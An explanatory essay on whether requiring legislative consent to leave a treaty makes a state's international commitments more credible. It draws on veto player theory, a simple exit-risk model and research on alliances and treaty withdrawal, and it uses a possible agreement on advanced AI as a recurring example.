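# Domestic veto players on treaty exit and the credibility of international commitments

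## Treaty exit, veto players and credible commitments

Treaty exit, also called withdrawal or denunciation, is a state's formal act of ending its membership of an international agreement. For many states, leaving is far easier than joining. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting to bring the country into a treaty under Article II of the Constitution, but modern presidents have mostly withdrawn from such treaties alone, by sending a signed notice to the other parties. In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, the legal scholar Harold Koh recalls an appeals judge's nearly forty-year-old warning that a rash president could pull the United States out of crucial treaties "with the stroke of a pen".

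Other governments know these rules too, and if they expect the next president to leave a treaty, they have less reason to make concessions to the current one. One proposed remedy is to require the legislature's consent to leave a treaty as well as to join it, on the theory that a promise is easier to believe if one person cannot revoke it. The theory is plausible, but it depends on an assumption about how foreign governments judge another country's domestic law.

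### How a state leaves

Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, defines withdrawal as a unilateral act, so the other parties need not agree. A multilateral agreement normally continues for the remaining states, while a bilateral one ends when either party leaves. A state that withdraws acts lawfully and publicly, and Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, argues that it therefore faces different sanctions and different damage to its reputation than a state that violates a treaty. Non-performance means failing to carry out an agreement while formally remaining a member. A government can often do this quietly, and requiring a legislative vote on exit does not prevent it.

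Most modern agreements contain a clause that permits withdrawal and sets its conditions. Many require a notice period between a party's formal notice of withdrawal and the date it takes legal effect. Some add a waiting period, during which no party may give notice. The Paris Agreement on climate change has both. No party could give notice until three years after the agreement entered into force, and the notice then needed a year to take effect. When President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, the earliest possible date under these rules was 4 November 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 study *Withdrawal from International Agreements*. The United States could have left sooner by withdrawing from the parent treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. That takes only a year and also ends a party's membership in the Paris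 Agreement, but the administration did not use this route at the time.

Negotiators seem to match these delays to the problem a treaty addresses. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) cites work by Barbara Koremenos showing that treaties are more likely to have long notice periods when they address enforcement problems, where members are tempted to cheat, and long waiting periods when they address commitment problems, where members may later change their minds. The treaty text therefore provides some protection against sudden exit even without a legislature's involvement.

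The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO 1980), sets the default rules for treaties with no exit clause. Article 54 allows a party to withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 sets a presumption against exit from treaties that make no provision for it. A party may leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

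The vague reference to a treaty's "nature" was a compromise. Helfer recounts that Humphrey Waldock, reporting in 1963 to the UN's International Law Commission, wanted to sort treaties by kind. States would have been able to leave treaties on trade, alliance or technical cooperation, while peace, boundary and disarmament treaties would have run indefinitely. The drafters disagreed over his lists. An agreement limiting advanced AI could plausibly count as either disarmament or technical cooperation, so its negotiators have good reason to include an exit clause.

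North Korea tested Article 56 in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could denounce the covenant, while the UN Secretary-General held that North Korea would need the consent of every other party. A state whose exit fails in this way remains a member and may be in breach if it stops performing its obligations. State practice is inconsistent, however. The United States purported to leave a protocol on consular disputes with immediate effect, despite the twelve-month rule.

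### Why promises between states are hard to believe

Helfer treats exit clauses as tools for managing risk, because a government has less to fear from joining a treaty if it knows it can leave when things go badly. States also use exit, or the threat of it, to change an organisation from outside. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, in 1984 and returned in 2003 after the organisation had dealt with American complaints.

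This freedom disadvantages the other members. Promises between states often have to last for decades. In that time, the promising state's interests may shift and its leaders will almost certainly change, and no higher authority can reliably make it comply. A commitment is credible if others expect the state to keep it despite these conditions.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, illustrates the difficulty. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. On the American side, much of that relief depended on presidential acts. President Obama revoked all or part of five executive orders, which a successor could restore. He also waived sanctions that Congress had imposed, but each waiver lasted only between 120 days and a year. In May 2018 the Congressional Research Service observed that nothing in domestic law would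 prevent President Trump from letting the waivers expire. Trump announced the American withdrawal days later. An agreement on advanced AI would raise the same worry if one state held back its own development because it expected its rivals to keep doing the same under their next leaders.

The vocabulary for the proposed remedy comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, who defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. Before a country joins a treaty, its existing policy is to stay out, and the legislature's veto protects that policy. Once the country joins, membership becomes the existing policy. If the legislature has no vote on exit, it loses its veto just when foreign partners would begin to value it.

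Legislative entrenchment, meaning legal rules that stop the executive from ending participation without a legislative vote, would restore the veto. How much these rules lower the risk of exit depends on how often the legislature would refuse and whether the executive would respect a refusal.

The case for entrenchment builds on a broader argument about signals, which Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021) summarise in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*. Legislative approval is difficult for an executive to win, so a leader who goes through the process shows that the promise is serious. By the same logic, requiring permission to withdraw makes the commitment more credible still. They also list weaknesses in the argument: a leader who stands to gain a great deal from early cheating may seek approval anyway, a demanding procedure may deter leaders from agreements that would have benefited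 the country, and the signal reveals nothing about the preferences of the leader's successors. The last objection weakens the case for relying on an entry vote, but applies much less to an exit vote, whose purpose is to constrain successors.

States did not necessarily adopt their rules to make their commitments credible. Cope and colleagues assembled data on 108 countries over nearly two hundred years and found that legal tradition and colonial inheritance explain most of the choices, while the search for international credibility has limited explanatory power. An inherited rule might still make a country's promises more believable, but the researchers did not investigate this.

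### Four American ways of making a commitment

The United States is a useful case because its presidents can often choose among several legal forms for an international agreement, each with its own procedure for entering into it. The table follows the Congressional Research Service's account.

| Form | Who approves it | Who has ended it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting; the president then ratifies | The president with Congress or the Senate in the nineteenth century; mostly the president alone later |
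| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary majorities of both houses, by a statute passed before or after the agreement | The president, sometimes on instructions from Congress |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, on constitutional authority alone | The president |
| Nonbinding commitment | The president or other executive officials | The president |

Presidents began terminating Article II treaties unilaterally around the turn of the twentieth century. The practice increased markedly under Franklin Roosevelt and eventually became normal. President Carter ended the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan this way, and President George W. Bush did the same with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) counts at least twelve major agreements that the first Trump administration left, five of them Article II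 treaties. The high bar for entry evidently did not prevent those exits, but whether it makes treaties last longer on average is a separate empirical question.

The United States usually makes trade agreements as congressional-executive agreements. The Congressional Research Service (2016) noted that every US free trade agreement then in force allowed a party to leave on advance notice. Congress has at times pushed presidents to end agreements. In 1986 it overrode President Reagan's veto of a sanctions law that instructed the Secretary of State to terminate an air services agreement with South Africa, and the administration complied. Congress was forcing a policy change in that case, which is nearly the opposite of what a veto player does. Presidents have also ended agreements that Congress had authorised in advance, sometimes without objection. Scholars disagree about whether a president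 may do the same with an agreement that Congress approved after it was concluded.

Sole executive agreements can cover important matters. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a security agreement with Ukraine and an agreement on the status of US forces in Ecuador among the agreements for which the State Department cited only the president's constitutional powers. Observers generally accept that a president who can make such an agreement alone can also end it alone. Outsiders cannot always tell which form an agreement takes. For example, the Obama administration called the Paris Agreement an executive agreement but never publicly explained which source of authority it relied on.

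A nonbinding commitment creates no obligation under international law, so a state can drop it at any time without a legal breach, though it may face political consequences. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway 2022) draws on databases of more than 3,000 American examples and argues that this form increasingly overshadows both treaties and executive agreements. Nonbinding agreements are attractive because they are flexible and have few procedural requirements, as the United States told the International Law Commission in 2025.

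In 2022, Congress responded to the growth of these instruments by requiring the Secretary of State to send it the significant ones every month. This requirement gives Congress information but no veto, and it exempts instruments based on defence or intelligence authorities.

### Lawful at home, effective abroad, expected by partners

Debates about treaty exit often conflate whether an exit is lawful domestically, whether it takes effect internationally, and whether treaty partners expect it.

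American law does not settle who can end a treaty. The Constitution contains no procedure for it, and when members of Congress challenged President Carter's termination of the Taiwan treaty in *Goldwater v. Carter*, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who holds the power. Other constitutions are often clearer. *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal* (Verdier and Versteeg 2019) surveys 101 countries from 1815 to 2013 and finds that several had recently restricted the executive's ability to withdraw without parliamentary approval. *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal* (Zuccari 2026) describes a similar tendency in Africa to give parliaments the power to withdraw.

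Whether an exit is effective under international law depends on compliance with the treaty's exit terms and a notice from the right official. Under the Vienna Convention, the signature of a head of state, head of government or foreign minister is enough. Article 46 lets a state disown its consent to join a treaty if that consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule on the power to conclude treaties, but Swaine points out in *International Foreign Relations Law* that the convention has no matching exception for leaving. An executive who defied the legislature could therefore break domestic law and still end the state's membership in the treaty. Conversely, Helfer's *Treaty Exit and Intra-Branch Conflict* notes that some withdrawals end a treaty's obligations in domestic law while the state remains bound internationally.

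A domestic check thus needs time to work before a withdrawal takes effect. In 2017 a South African court held that the government needed parliament's approval to leave the International Criminal Court, and the government revoked its notice before the withdrawal took effect. Swaine suggests that negotiators could plan for such cases by delaying when a notice takes effect or by requiring a departing state to disclose its domestic authority to leave.

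A commitment's credibility depends on what partners expect, and the law only partly determines that. A president may have an undisputed right to leave an agreement, yet no foreign government expects him to, because membership suits him and any likely successor. Partners may also discount a statute that forbids exit, because they know a signed notice of withdrawal could take effect internationally before any court ruled. Partners use the law as evidence of a country's future conduct, along with its record.

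Partners may draw different lessons from that record. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that withdrawing from a treaty harms a state's relations with the remaining members, who then ratify fewer agreements with it. If so, the governments with the most reason to want a legislative check are those that have already seen the same partner withdraw, and they may also be the hardest to convince that the check will prevent another withdrawal.

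## How a required legislative vote changes the chance of exit

A required legislative vote can stop a treaty exit only if the legislature would sometimes vote no. Tsebelis's theory of veto players gives a way to work out when an additional veto makes policy harder to change and when it makes no difference.

### When an additional veto player matters

In veto player theory, policy can move from the status quo, the policy now in force, only to alternatives that every veto player prefers. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls these alternatives the winset of the status quo. When the winset is small, large changes are impossible and policy is stable. The winset tends to shrink as the number of veto players grows or their preferences move further apart. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, adds that internal cohesion also tends to shrink it, because a legislature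 whose members largely agree with one another contains fewer possible majorities for change.

In a simple example, a country's regulation of some activity is rated from 0 to 10 for strictness, and a treaty holds it at 6. Three parties have ideal policies at 1, 3 and 5, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. If the parties at 1 and 3 hold vetoes, they can agree on any policy between 0 and 6. If the parties at 1 and 5 hold them instead, the party at 5 will accept only policies between 4 and 6, so the room for change falls by two-thirds. Giving the party at 3 a veto as well changes nothing, because it already prefers every policy between 4 and 6 to the status quo. This illustrates Tsebelis's absorption rule, which holds that a veto player adds nothing if its preferences lie within the range that the other veto players already cover.

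Exit is usually a yes-or-no choice, which makes an extra veto even less likely to change the outcome, because a legislature can disagree a good deal with the executive about policy and still prefer leaving to staying. Suppose leaving the treaty would move the country's policy from 6 to 2. The midpoint is 4, so anyone with an ideal policy below 4 prefers to leave. An executive at 1 wants to leave. A legislature at 3 wants stricter rules than the executive but still votes for exit, while a legislature at 5 votes against it.

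In parliamentary systems, the legislature is usually absorbed as a veto player, meaning that requiring its vote adds no separate veto. Parliament chooses the government, and a government with a majority can normally expect to win a vote on leaving a treaty. For this reason, Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, counts Westminster systems such as Britain's as having a single veto player. In a coalition, each governing party usually has a veto already, so exit may be difficult even if the law does not require a vote.

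A legal power can matter under one government and not under the next. When President Mitterrand faced a hostile right-wing majority in the French parliament, he refused to sign its government's ordinances. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Tsebelis points out that when the president and the majority belong to the same camp, the choice between an ordinance and a law makes no significant political difference.

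The United States elects its president and Congress separately. If American parties were perfectly disciplined, the presidency, the House and the Senate would act as a single veto player whenever one party controlled all three. But members often vote against their party, so Tsebelis treats the three institutions as separate veto players whose positions move closer together or further apart over time. A president whose party controls Congress is more likely to win consent to exit, but is not certain to get it.

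The size of the required majority matters too. On the same scale, suppose the median legislator is at 3 and the legislator whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority is at 5. The executive can then leave under a simple-majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule. The Senate has a similar hurdle even without a special rule, because it takes three-fifths of senators to end a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate to prevent a vote. If the law required Congress to consent to exit by ordinary legislation, a president would usually need some votes from the other party. Absences can also increase the share of votes needed. If a rule requires a majority of all members and a quarter of them are absent, exit needs two-thirds of those present.

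### From stable policy to believable promises

Tsebelis does not treat stability as good in itself, since people want the status quo protected only if they like it. Keefer and Stasavage (2003), in *The Limits of Delegation*, their work on monetary policy, stress that stability is also different from credibility. As Kiesow Cortez summarises the distinction in *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements*, policy is stable when politicians can agree on few alternatives to it, and credible when they are unlikely to break a promise after others have relied on it. Kiesow Cortez argues that stability makes credibility easier to achieve.

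Kiesow Cortez also distinguishes two reasons why governments bind themselves. A leader may fear being tempted to break a promise once others have acted on it, or may want to stop a successor from undoing it. Requiring a legislative vote on exit addresses both problems, since either leader would need the legislature's consent. It may also discourage lobbying. In a model by Scott Gehlbach and Edmund Malesky that Kiesow Cortez describes, lobbying for a change costs more when there are more veto players, because interest groups have to win over more people. Gehlbach and Malesky found that post-communist countries with more veto players were less likely to reverse their reforms, though those reforms were domestic policies, not treaties.

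The political scientist Lisa Martin applied similar reasoning to foreign policy in her book *Democratic Commitments* (2000). Alm and Burkhart's review of the book lists her four hypotheses: legislatures seek a formal role in international cooperation when they disagree more with the executive; executives cannot evade legislative influence by manipulating how legislatures take part; a formal legislative role makes a state's commitments more credible; and greater credibility leads to more cooperation.

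In Martin's account, legislatures affect international commitments mainly through implementation. Democratic governments nearly always need their legislatures to carry out agreements, so a promise that the legislature dislikes may fail at home even if diplomats negotiated it skilfully. Her case studies fit this account. American attempts to use food aid for purposes that required long-term commitments, in Egypt, India and elsewhere, failed without congressional support. Denmark's parliament takes part early in European negotiations, and Martin argues that countries with this practice implement agreements at a much higher rate.

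Alm and Burkhart admire the historical work but note that the book relies heavily on other researchers' data and does not cover environmental agreements. Martin also studied legislatures that help make and carry out agreements, whereas a legislature could have a vote on exit without either role. Her findings therefore support an exit vote only indirectly, for instance if legislators who helped shape an agreement are less willing to abandon it.

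An exit vote also differs from the signal a leader sends by winning approval to join. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) uses James Fearon's terms "tying hands" and "sinking costs" for the two mechanisms. An exit vote ties hands, whereas a president who goes through the Senate's slow treaty procedure sinks costs. *The President and International Commitments* (Martin 2003) interprets using that procedure as a signal of intent to comply.

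Foreign governments have to judge these domestic constraints from outside. In *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, Cowhey (1993) argues that few countries will give more than token support to a multilateral arrangement such as NATO unless the great powers' commitments to it are credible. He compares the United States and Japan on their electoral systems, their division of powers and how easily outsiders can observe their politics.

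In Cowhey's account, reversing a major American commitment takes a change of party in both the presidency and Congress. After the Second World War, even that might not have been enough, because in 1948 thirty of the fifty-one Republican senators reliably supported the foreign policy of President Truman, a Democrat. To win congressional support, however, negotiators weakened the International Monetary Fund's power to supervise domestic economic policies.

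Japan had no comparable division. When Cowhey wrote, the Liberal Democratic Party had controlled the lower house since 1955, and usually the upper house as well. Under the absorption rule, a required vote in parliament would have added little to the government's own consent in most of those years. Politicians also had weak incentives to specialise in foreign policy, which brought in little campaign money.

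Cowhey's claim about the United States fits commitments that need continuing laws and funding from Congress, but it fits withdrawal less well because presidents have left treaties without asking Congress. A required vote on exit would give treaties the protection against withdrawal that Cowhey thought American commitments already had.

### A simple model of exit risk

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions rather than estimates. Let p be the chance in any year that the executive wants to leave an agreement. The chance of consent, q, is the probability that the legislature then approves. The chance of bypass, e, is the probability that the executive leaves anyway after a refusal. The state can thus leave with the legislature's consent or in spite of its refusal, and the yearly risk of exit is

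h = p[q + (1 − q)e]

The chance that the state is still a member after T years is (1 − h)^T. The table uses p = 0.10 and T = 10.

| Legislative check | Yearly exit risk | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 35% |
| Legislature often refuses (q = 0.3), rule always holds (e = 0) | 3% | 74% |
| Legislature often refuses (q = 0.3), executive bypasses half of refusals (e = 0.5) | 6.5% | 51% |
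| Legislature usually consents (q = 0.9), rule always holds (e = 0) | 9% | 39% |

A required legislative vote prevents an exit only if the legislature refuses and the refusal holds. The probability of both is (1 − q)(1 − e), where q is the probability that the legislature approves the exit and e is the probability that the executive bypasses a refusal. If the legislature refuses 70% of the time but the executive bypasses half of those refusals, the vote prevents only 35% of the exits that the executive wants. A legislature that refused only 35% of the time would prevent the same share if the executive could never bypass a refusal.

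The benefit also depends on how often executives want to leave. If p is only 1%, the agreement has a 90% chance of lasting ten years even without a check, and an unbreakable rule with q = 0.3 raises this to 97%. That is a gain of 7 percentage points, compared with 39 points when p is 10%.

Refusals may be rare even when the check works well. Martin notes that executives anticipate how legislators will react, so a legislature can have influence without visibly doing anything. In the model, p covers every year when the executive wants to leave, including those when it never asks for a vote because it expects to lose. A count of failed exit votes would miss these cases.

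The formula also treats each year's vote as independent, although a legislature that refused last year will probably refuse again. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 70% of legislatures never consent, 30% always do, and their members never change. If the rule cannot be broken, the average chance of lasting ten years rises from 74% to 80%. But the required vote gives a partner no protection if the legislature always consents, so the partner has good reason to find out which kind it faces.

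### What a foreign partner would do

Suppose that a foreign government must pay a cost C when the agreement begins, perhaps by closing facilities or halting an AI development programme. It gains a benefit b in every year that the agreement lasts. If the other state leaves, it suffers a loss L from being left behind, because its rival can race ahead while it is still rebuilding what it gave up. Ignoring any discount for later years, the government should pay the cost only if

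b[(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)^T] − L[1 − (1 − h)^T] > C

The first term is the expected benefit over the agreement's likely life, and the second is the expected loss from exit. Let b equal 1 and C equal 5, so that the initial cost equals five years of benefits. If exit causes the partner no loss, the partner should join in all four cases in the table, because the expected benefits exceed the initial cost in each, ranging from 5.9 without a check to 8.5 with the strongest one.

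If the partner also loses 5 when the other state exits, joining is worthwhile only under the strongest check, which gives it an expected net gain of 2.2. The partner would expect to lose 0.4 if the executive could bypass half of the legislature's refusals, 1.9 if the legislature usually consented to exit, and 2.4 if there were no check. Partners need a much more reliable check when exit would leave them badly exposed than when they could easily recover.

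Besides joining fully or staying out, the partner could make smaller concessions, or make them in stages so that it never has too much at risk. Requiring a legislative vote on exit might therefore lead a partner to concede more, even if it would have joined without that requirement.

### When the risk jumps at elections

The chance that an executive wants to leave probably changes over time. A president who has just negotiated an agreement will rarely want to abandon it, but a successor may have campaigned against it. Suppose that a president concludes an agreement early in a term, and that p is 2% in every year except the first year of each later term, when it is 34%. Over a full later term, p still averages 10% a year.

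Without a check, the agreement now has a 92% chance of lasting its first four years, compared with 66% when p is a constant 10%. Its chance of lasting ten years is only 37%, because the risk of exit is high in the fifth and ninth years. A partner that would recover its costs within the current term hardly needs an exit vote. If recovery would take a decade, the partner has to consider leaders who are not yet in office. If an agreement is signed near the end of a term, the jump in risk comes almost immediately.

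An unbreakable rule with q = 0.3 raises the chance of remaining in the treaty for ten years from 37% to 77%. However, the election that brings in a president who wants to leave may also bring in a Congress that agrees. If q rises to 0.8 in the two dangerous years, the chance of remaining falls to 51%. A partner should therefore consider how the legislature would vote under a president who wanted to leave, since the current legislature might vote differently.

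Staggered elections weaken this link. Kiesow Cortez quotes the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, who observed that the House, the Senate and the president answer to different electorates on different timetables. A single election may therefore not give opponents of an agreement control of every branch they need.

### What the argument requires

The first of the argument's four conditions is that the legislature's preferences differ from the executive's when exit is in question. Stasavage (2002) makes a similar point about government debt in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*. Economic historians often credit England's constitutional changes after 1688 with making its promises to lenders more believable. Stasavage argues that multiple veto points can have this effect, but only under some arrangements of partisan interests. In a book on the same subject, Stasavage concludes that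 the growth of the Whig Party did as much as the constitutional changes to improve Britain's access to finance, and that similar institutions would probably not have helped France. Under Martin's first hypothesis, legislatures will demand a vote on exit when they distrust the executive, but a later election can align their preferences while the rule stays the same.

The rule also works only if the executive obeys it and has no lawful way around it. Mitterrand's opponents could lawfully avoid his veto by using a different procedure. A law on treaty exit could leave a similar gap if it covered the Paris Agreement but not its parent convention.

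Partners must be able to see both the legislature's preferences and the strength of the rule. Britain tried to do this in 1944 by following American opinion polls, which showed 71% support for the United Nations in the Midwest. By contrast, Cowhey notes that Soviet secrecy made Moscow's position on arms control less credible. An effective check that partners do not trust may still prevent exits, but it will not win many concessions. In the example above, a partner that wrongly believed the executive could bypass half of the legislature's refusals would stay out of an agreement worth joining.

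Finally, the executive must not be able to stop carrying out the agreement while remaining a member. Cowhey acknowledges that treaties can weaken in practice if Congress goes along. Suppose the legislature refuses 70% of exits and the rule always holds, but half of the executives it refuses stop carrying out the agreement instead. The state still has a 74% chance of being a member after ten years, but only a 51% chance of having kept up its side of the agreement. If the state stops, its partner can still accuse it of a breach but loses most of the practical benefits. To prevent this, the legislature needs control over the laws and money that the agreement depends on, which a vote on exit does not give it.

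## Whether states with more domestic checks keep their commitments better

If veto players make a state's promises more reliable, states with more of them should break and leave fewer agreements. Most researchers who have tested this compare democracies with other states. Democracies usually have more veto players, but they also have competitive elections, independent courts and a free press, any of which could change how a government treats its commitments. Few researchers count veto players directly, and even fewer examine who had the power to stop an exit.

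### Military alliances

Much of the evidence comes from military alliances. In *Premature Alliance Termination* (2006), published the next year as *Terminating Alliances*, Leeds and Savun followed 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 and recorded how each one ended.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| It expired on schedule | 47 | 7.9 years |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11.2 years |
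| A member violated it or abandoned it early | 105 | 8.8 years |
| The members renegotiated their main obligations | 75 | 14.3 years |
| It was still in force, or continued under a new agreement with the same main obligations | 44 | – |

Alliances that ended in violation lasted slightly longer on average than those that ran their agreed course. Duration is therefore a poor measure of reliability, although earlier research often used it as one.

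Leeds and Savun instead estimated the risk of each kind of ending separately, among the alliances still in force at any given time. The risk of violation was 55% lower when the members were democracies. They scored each alliance 0, 1 or 2 by its number of democratic members, and their coefficient implies that the 55% applies to each democratic member, so an alliance of two democracies would have had a 79% lower risk than an alliance with none.

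These differences are large, but they are based on few cases, since only 7% of the alliances, about twenty, joined two democracies. The study also does not identify which partner broke an alliance, so when a democracy was allied with a non-democracy, the democracy could have been the one that broke it. A state counted as democratic only while it remained a democracy, so the estimate leaves out the risk that a partner's domestic checks will collapse. Finally, "violation" covers both breaking a major provision and abandoning the alliance before its scheduled end, and a legislative vote on exit could prevent only the second.

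Leeds and Savun also tested something closer to a legislative check. About three-quarters of the alliances were formal treaties that needed ratification under the members' constitutions, while the rest were less formal documents such as executive agreements and exchanges of diplomatic notes. They expected members to violate the ratified treaties less often, but found no significant difference. They estimated a 20% lower risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% lower to 48% higher, so the true effect could be a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. They also found weak evidence that members were less likely to renegotiate ratified treaties, which would mean that formality made alliances harder to adapt.

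Other features mattered more. Alliances that also promised cooperation on non-military matters, such as trade, had a 62% lower risk of violation, perhaps because a state that broke the military promise would lose the other benefits too. A substantial change in either member's political institutions raised the risk of early termination (through violation or renegotiation) by 53%, and a shift in either member's relative power raised it by 88%. A partner worried about exit therefore has good reason to consider what could change a government's interests as well as who could stop it from leaving.

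Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied how changes of leadership affected bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. When a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous one, nondemocracies became more likely to abandon an alliance. Such changes had no comparable effect in democracies, although the usual worry about democracies is that they replace their leaders so often.

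This is probably the most relevant alliance finding for an exit vote, whose main purpose is to restrain successors. But Leeds and colleagues compared types of government, not rules on exit, and several mechanisms could explain the result. Legislatures may restrain new democratic leaders, or parties that can win elections may already hold similar views about alliances. In the second case, an exit vote would add little. The pattern may not hold for every subject. Trade policy tends to change when a new leader has a different base of support, in democracies and nondemocracies alike.

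### Do democracies fight for their allies?

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, object to treating durable alliances as proof of reliable allies. They found that democracies were less likely than other states to intervene on behalf of an ally at war. They argue that democracies have trouble guaranteeing costly action in the future because majorities change, and the majority that welcomed an alliance may no longer exist when the time comes to fight.

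Much of this is compatible with the findings on abrogation, because a democracy could stay in an alliance for fifty years and still fail to send troops when the treaty required them. Domestic checks might even produce both outcomes, since a legislature that can block withdrawal may also be able to block entry into a war.

Some of the disagreement is real, however. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) also examines wartime behaviour and reports that states fulfil their alliance commitments about 75% of the time, and that nondemocracies are more likely to fail to do so. The answer depends partly on how a researcher defines failure. A defensive pact may not require a state to help an ally that started the war, so a researcher who simply counts which states joined the fighting will record some permissible absences as broken promises.

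Wars are also an unrepresentative test of whether states keep their alliance commitments. An attacker has good reason to choose victims whose allies it expects to stay out, so the most dependable alliances may rarely face a war. If democracies have more of these alliances, their wartime record will make them look less reliable than they are.

*Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, notes that Poland increased its military budget by 60% after Russia invaded Ukraine, despite President Biden's pledge to defend all NATO territory. The increase may reflect doubt about the pledge, but a country whose neighbour has become more dangerous might spend more even if it fully trusted its allies.

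A state in an agreement on advanced AI would need its partner to keep observing the limits when doing so becomes burdensome, just as a state in an alliance needs its ally to send troops when war breaks out.

### Who leaves international organisations

Research on withdrawal from international organisations covers only formal exits, whereas the alliance data mix exits with breaches. In *Hello, Goodbye*, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) compiled about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945 and tested explanations based on domestic politics, the organisations and relations between states. States were more likely to leave when their preferences diverged from those of the other members, when other states had already left, and when the organisation's membership became less democratic. Nationalism was not the main driver of withdrawal.

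*Exit from International Organizations* (2025) extends an earlier study to 198 states and 534 organisations over more than a century, and argues that states use exit to bargain for institutional change. The United States left UNESCO in 1984 and later returned, which fits this account.

These findings mostly explain why a government wants to leave, which is p in the model of exit risk. Whether a legislature would then refuse depends on the source of the dissatisfaction. If a country's interests have moved away from those of the other members, its legislators may well have moved too, in which case they will approve the exit. A legislative veto is more useful when only the leader's views have diverged. The veto would also make threats to leave less convincing, because other members could question whether the legislature would agree. That might protect an organisation from opportunistic threats,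 but it would also weaken a government with a legitimate complaint.

All such estimates are fragile because withdrawals are rare. The two hundred cases are spread over seven decades and hundreds of organisations, so there are few for any particular combination of domestic institutions. When several states withdraw together, their decisions are not independent evidence.

It may also be a mistake to treat all exits alike. Bang-Jensen's dissertation on treaty withdrawal, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, distinguishes principled from pragmatic exit and argues that which one a state tends towards depends on factors such as political trust, in combination with how legalised the treaty is. A legislative vote could plausibly work better against one kind of exit than the other, and an average across all exits would hide that difference.

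### Carrying out human rights agreements

Yonatan Lupu (2015), in *Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements*, counted veto players rather than using democracy as a proxy. He found that human rights agreements improved governments' behaviour more in states with more legislative veto players. A plausible reason is that executives in these states have more trouble getting the legislature to pass laws that weaken an agreement's domestic effect.

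This evidence is about states failing to carry out their treaty commitments. Requiring a vote before a state leaves a treaty does not prevent such failures, but Lupu's result suggests that legislatures can help prevent them through their general power over domestic law.

Governments choose which treaties to join, which usually complicates this research. Those that ratify a human rights agreement may already have been planning to improve, and states with many legislative veto players differ from others in ways that also affect repression. Human rights agreements also protect people inside the country, who can sue, protest and vote when the government breaks its promise. But the main victims of a breach of an AI agreement might be foreign governments, and the public might not know about it.

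### The cost at entry

In *Vetoing Co-operation* (2007), Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Jon Pevehouse studied which pairs of countries formed preferential trading arrangements, in which members lower trade barriers for one another, over the second half of the twentieth century. They found that the more veto players the two countries had, the less likely they were to form one. A trade agreement usually hurts some domestic producers, and each additional veto player is another actor who might block it on their behalf.

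Democracy, unlike the number of veto players, is associated with more trade agreements. Mansfield, Milner and Peter Rosendorff reported in 2002 that two democracies were about twice as likely to form one as a democracy and an autocracy, and roughly four times as likely as two autocracies. Elections may give leaders reasons to seek trade agreements even as veto players make them harder to approve. A study that uses democracy to measure domestic checks could therefore get the direction of their effect wrong.

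Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, looked at the approval rules themselves. They tracked about 160 countries and 220 environmental treaties open for ratification between 1950 and 2000, checking each year whether a country that had not yet ratified a treaty did so, for a total of 538,036 observations.

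A requirement for legislative approval had no significant effect on ratification overall, and neither did a requirement for a simple majority. Ratification was less likely where the constitution required a supermajority, and the coefficient implies about 32% lower odds in any year than in a country where the executive could ratify alone. The United States alone did not account for this effect.

The average yearly chance of ratification was below 1%, so the difference in any one year is tiny, but it accumulates. If the yearly chance were 1%, a country would have an 18% chance of joining within twenty years. Reducing the yearly odds by 32% would lower that to about 13%.

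Demanding treaties were also less likely to be ratified. Spilker and Koubi classified a treaty as "hard" if it had at least two of three features: quantified targets, provisions for monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. Hard treaties had about 24% lower odds of ratification than soft ones. A soft treaty that needed a simple majority had more than twice the predicted chance of ratification of a hard treaty that needed a supermajority. An AI agreement with measurable limits and inspections would be a hard treaty, and under Article II it would need approval from two-thirds of the senators voting.

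The main weakness is that Spilker and Koubi applied the constitutional rules in force in 2007 to every year back to 1950, so some countries will have the wrong rule for part of the period. Leaving out countries in political transition, where constitutional changes were most likely, did not alter the main results. A supermajority rule could also accompany other political features that slow ratification, and the study cannot fully separate their effects.

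### How entry rules can imitate reliability

Domestic checks can make agreements harder to join, which complicates the evidence on reliability. If a strict approval process keeps a state out of the agreements it would have been most likely to leave, its record will look better even if nothing restrains it after it joins. This is a selection effect, because the better record comes from which agreements the state enters.

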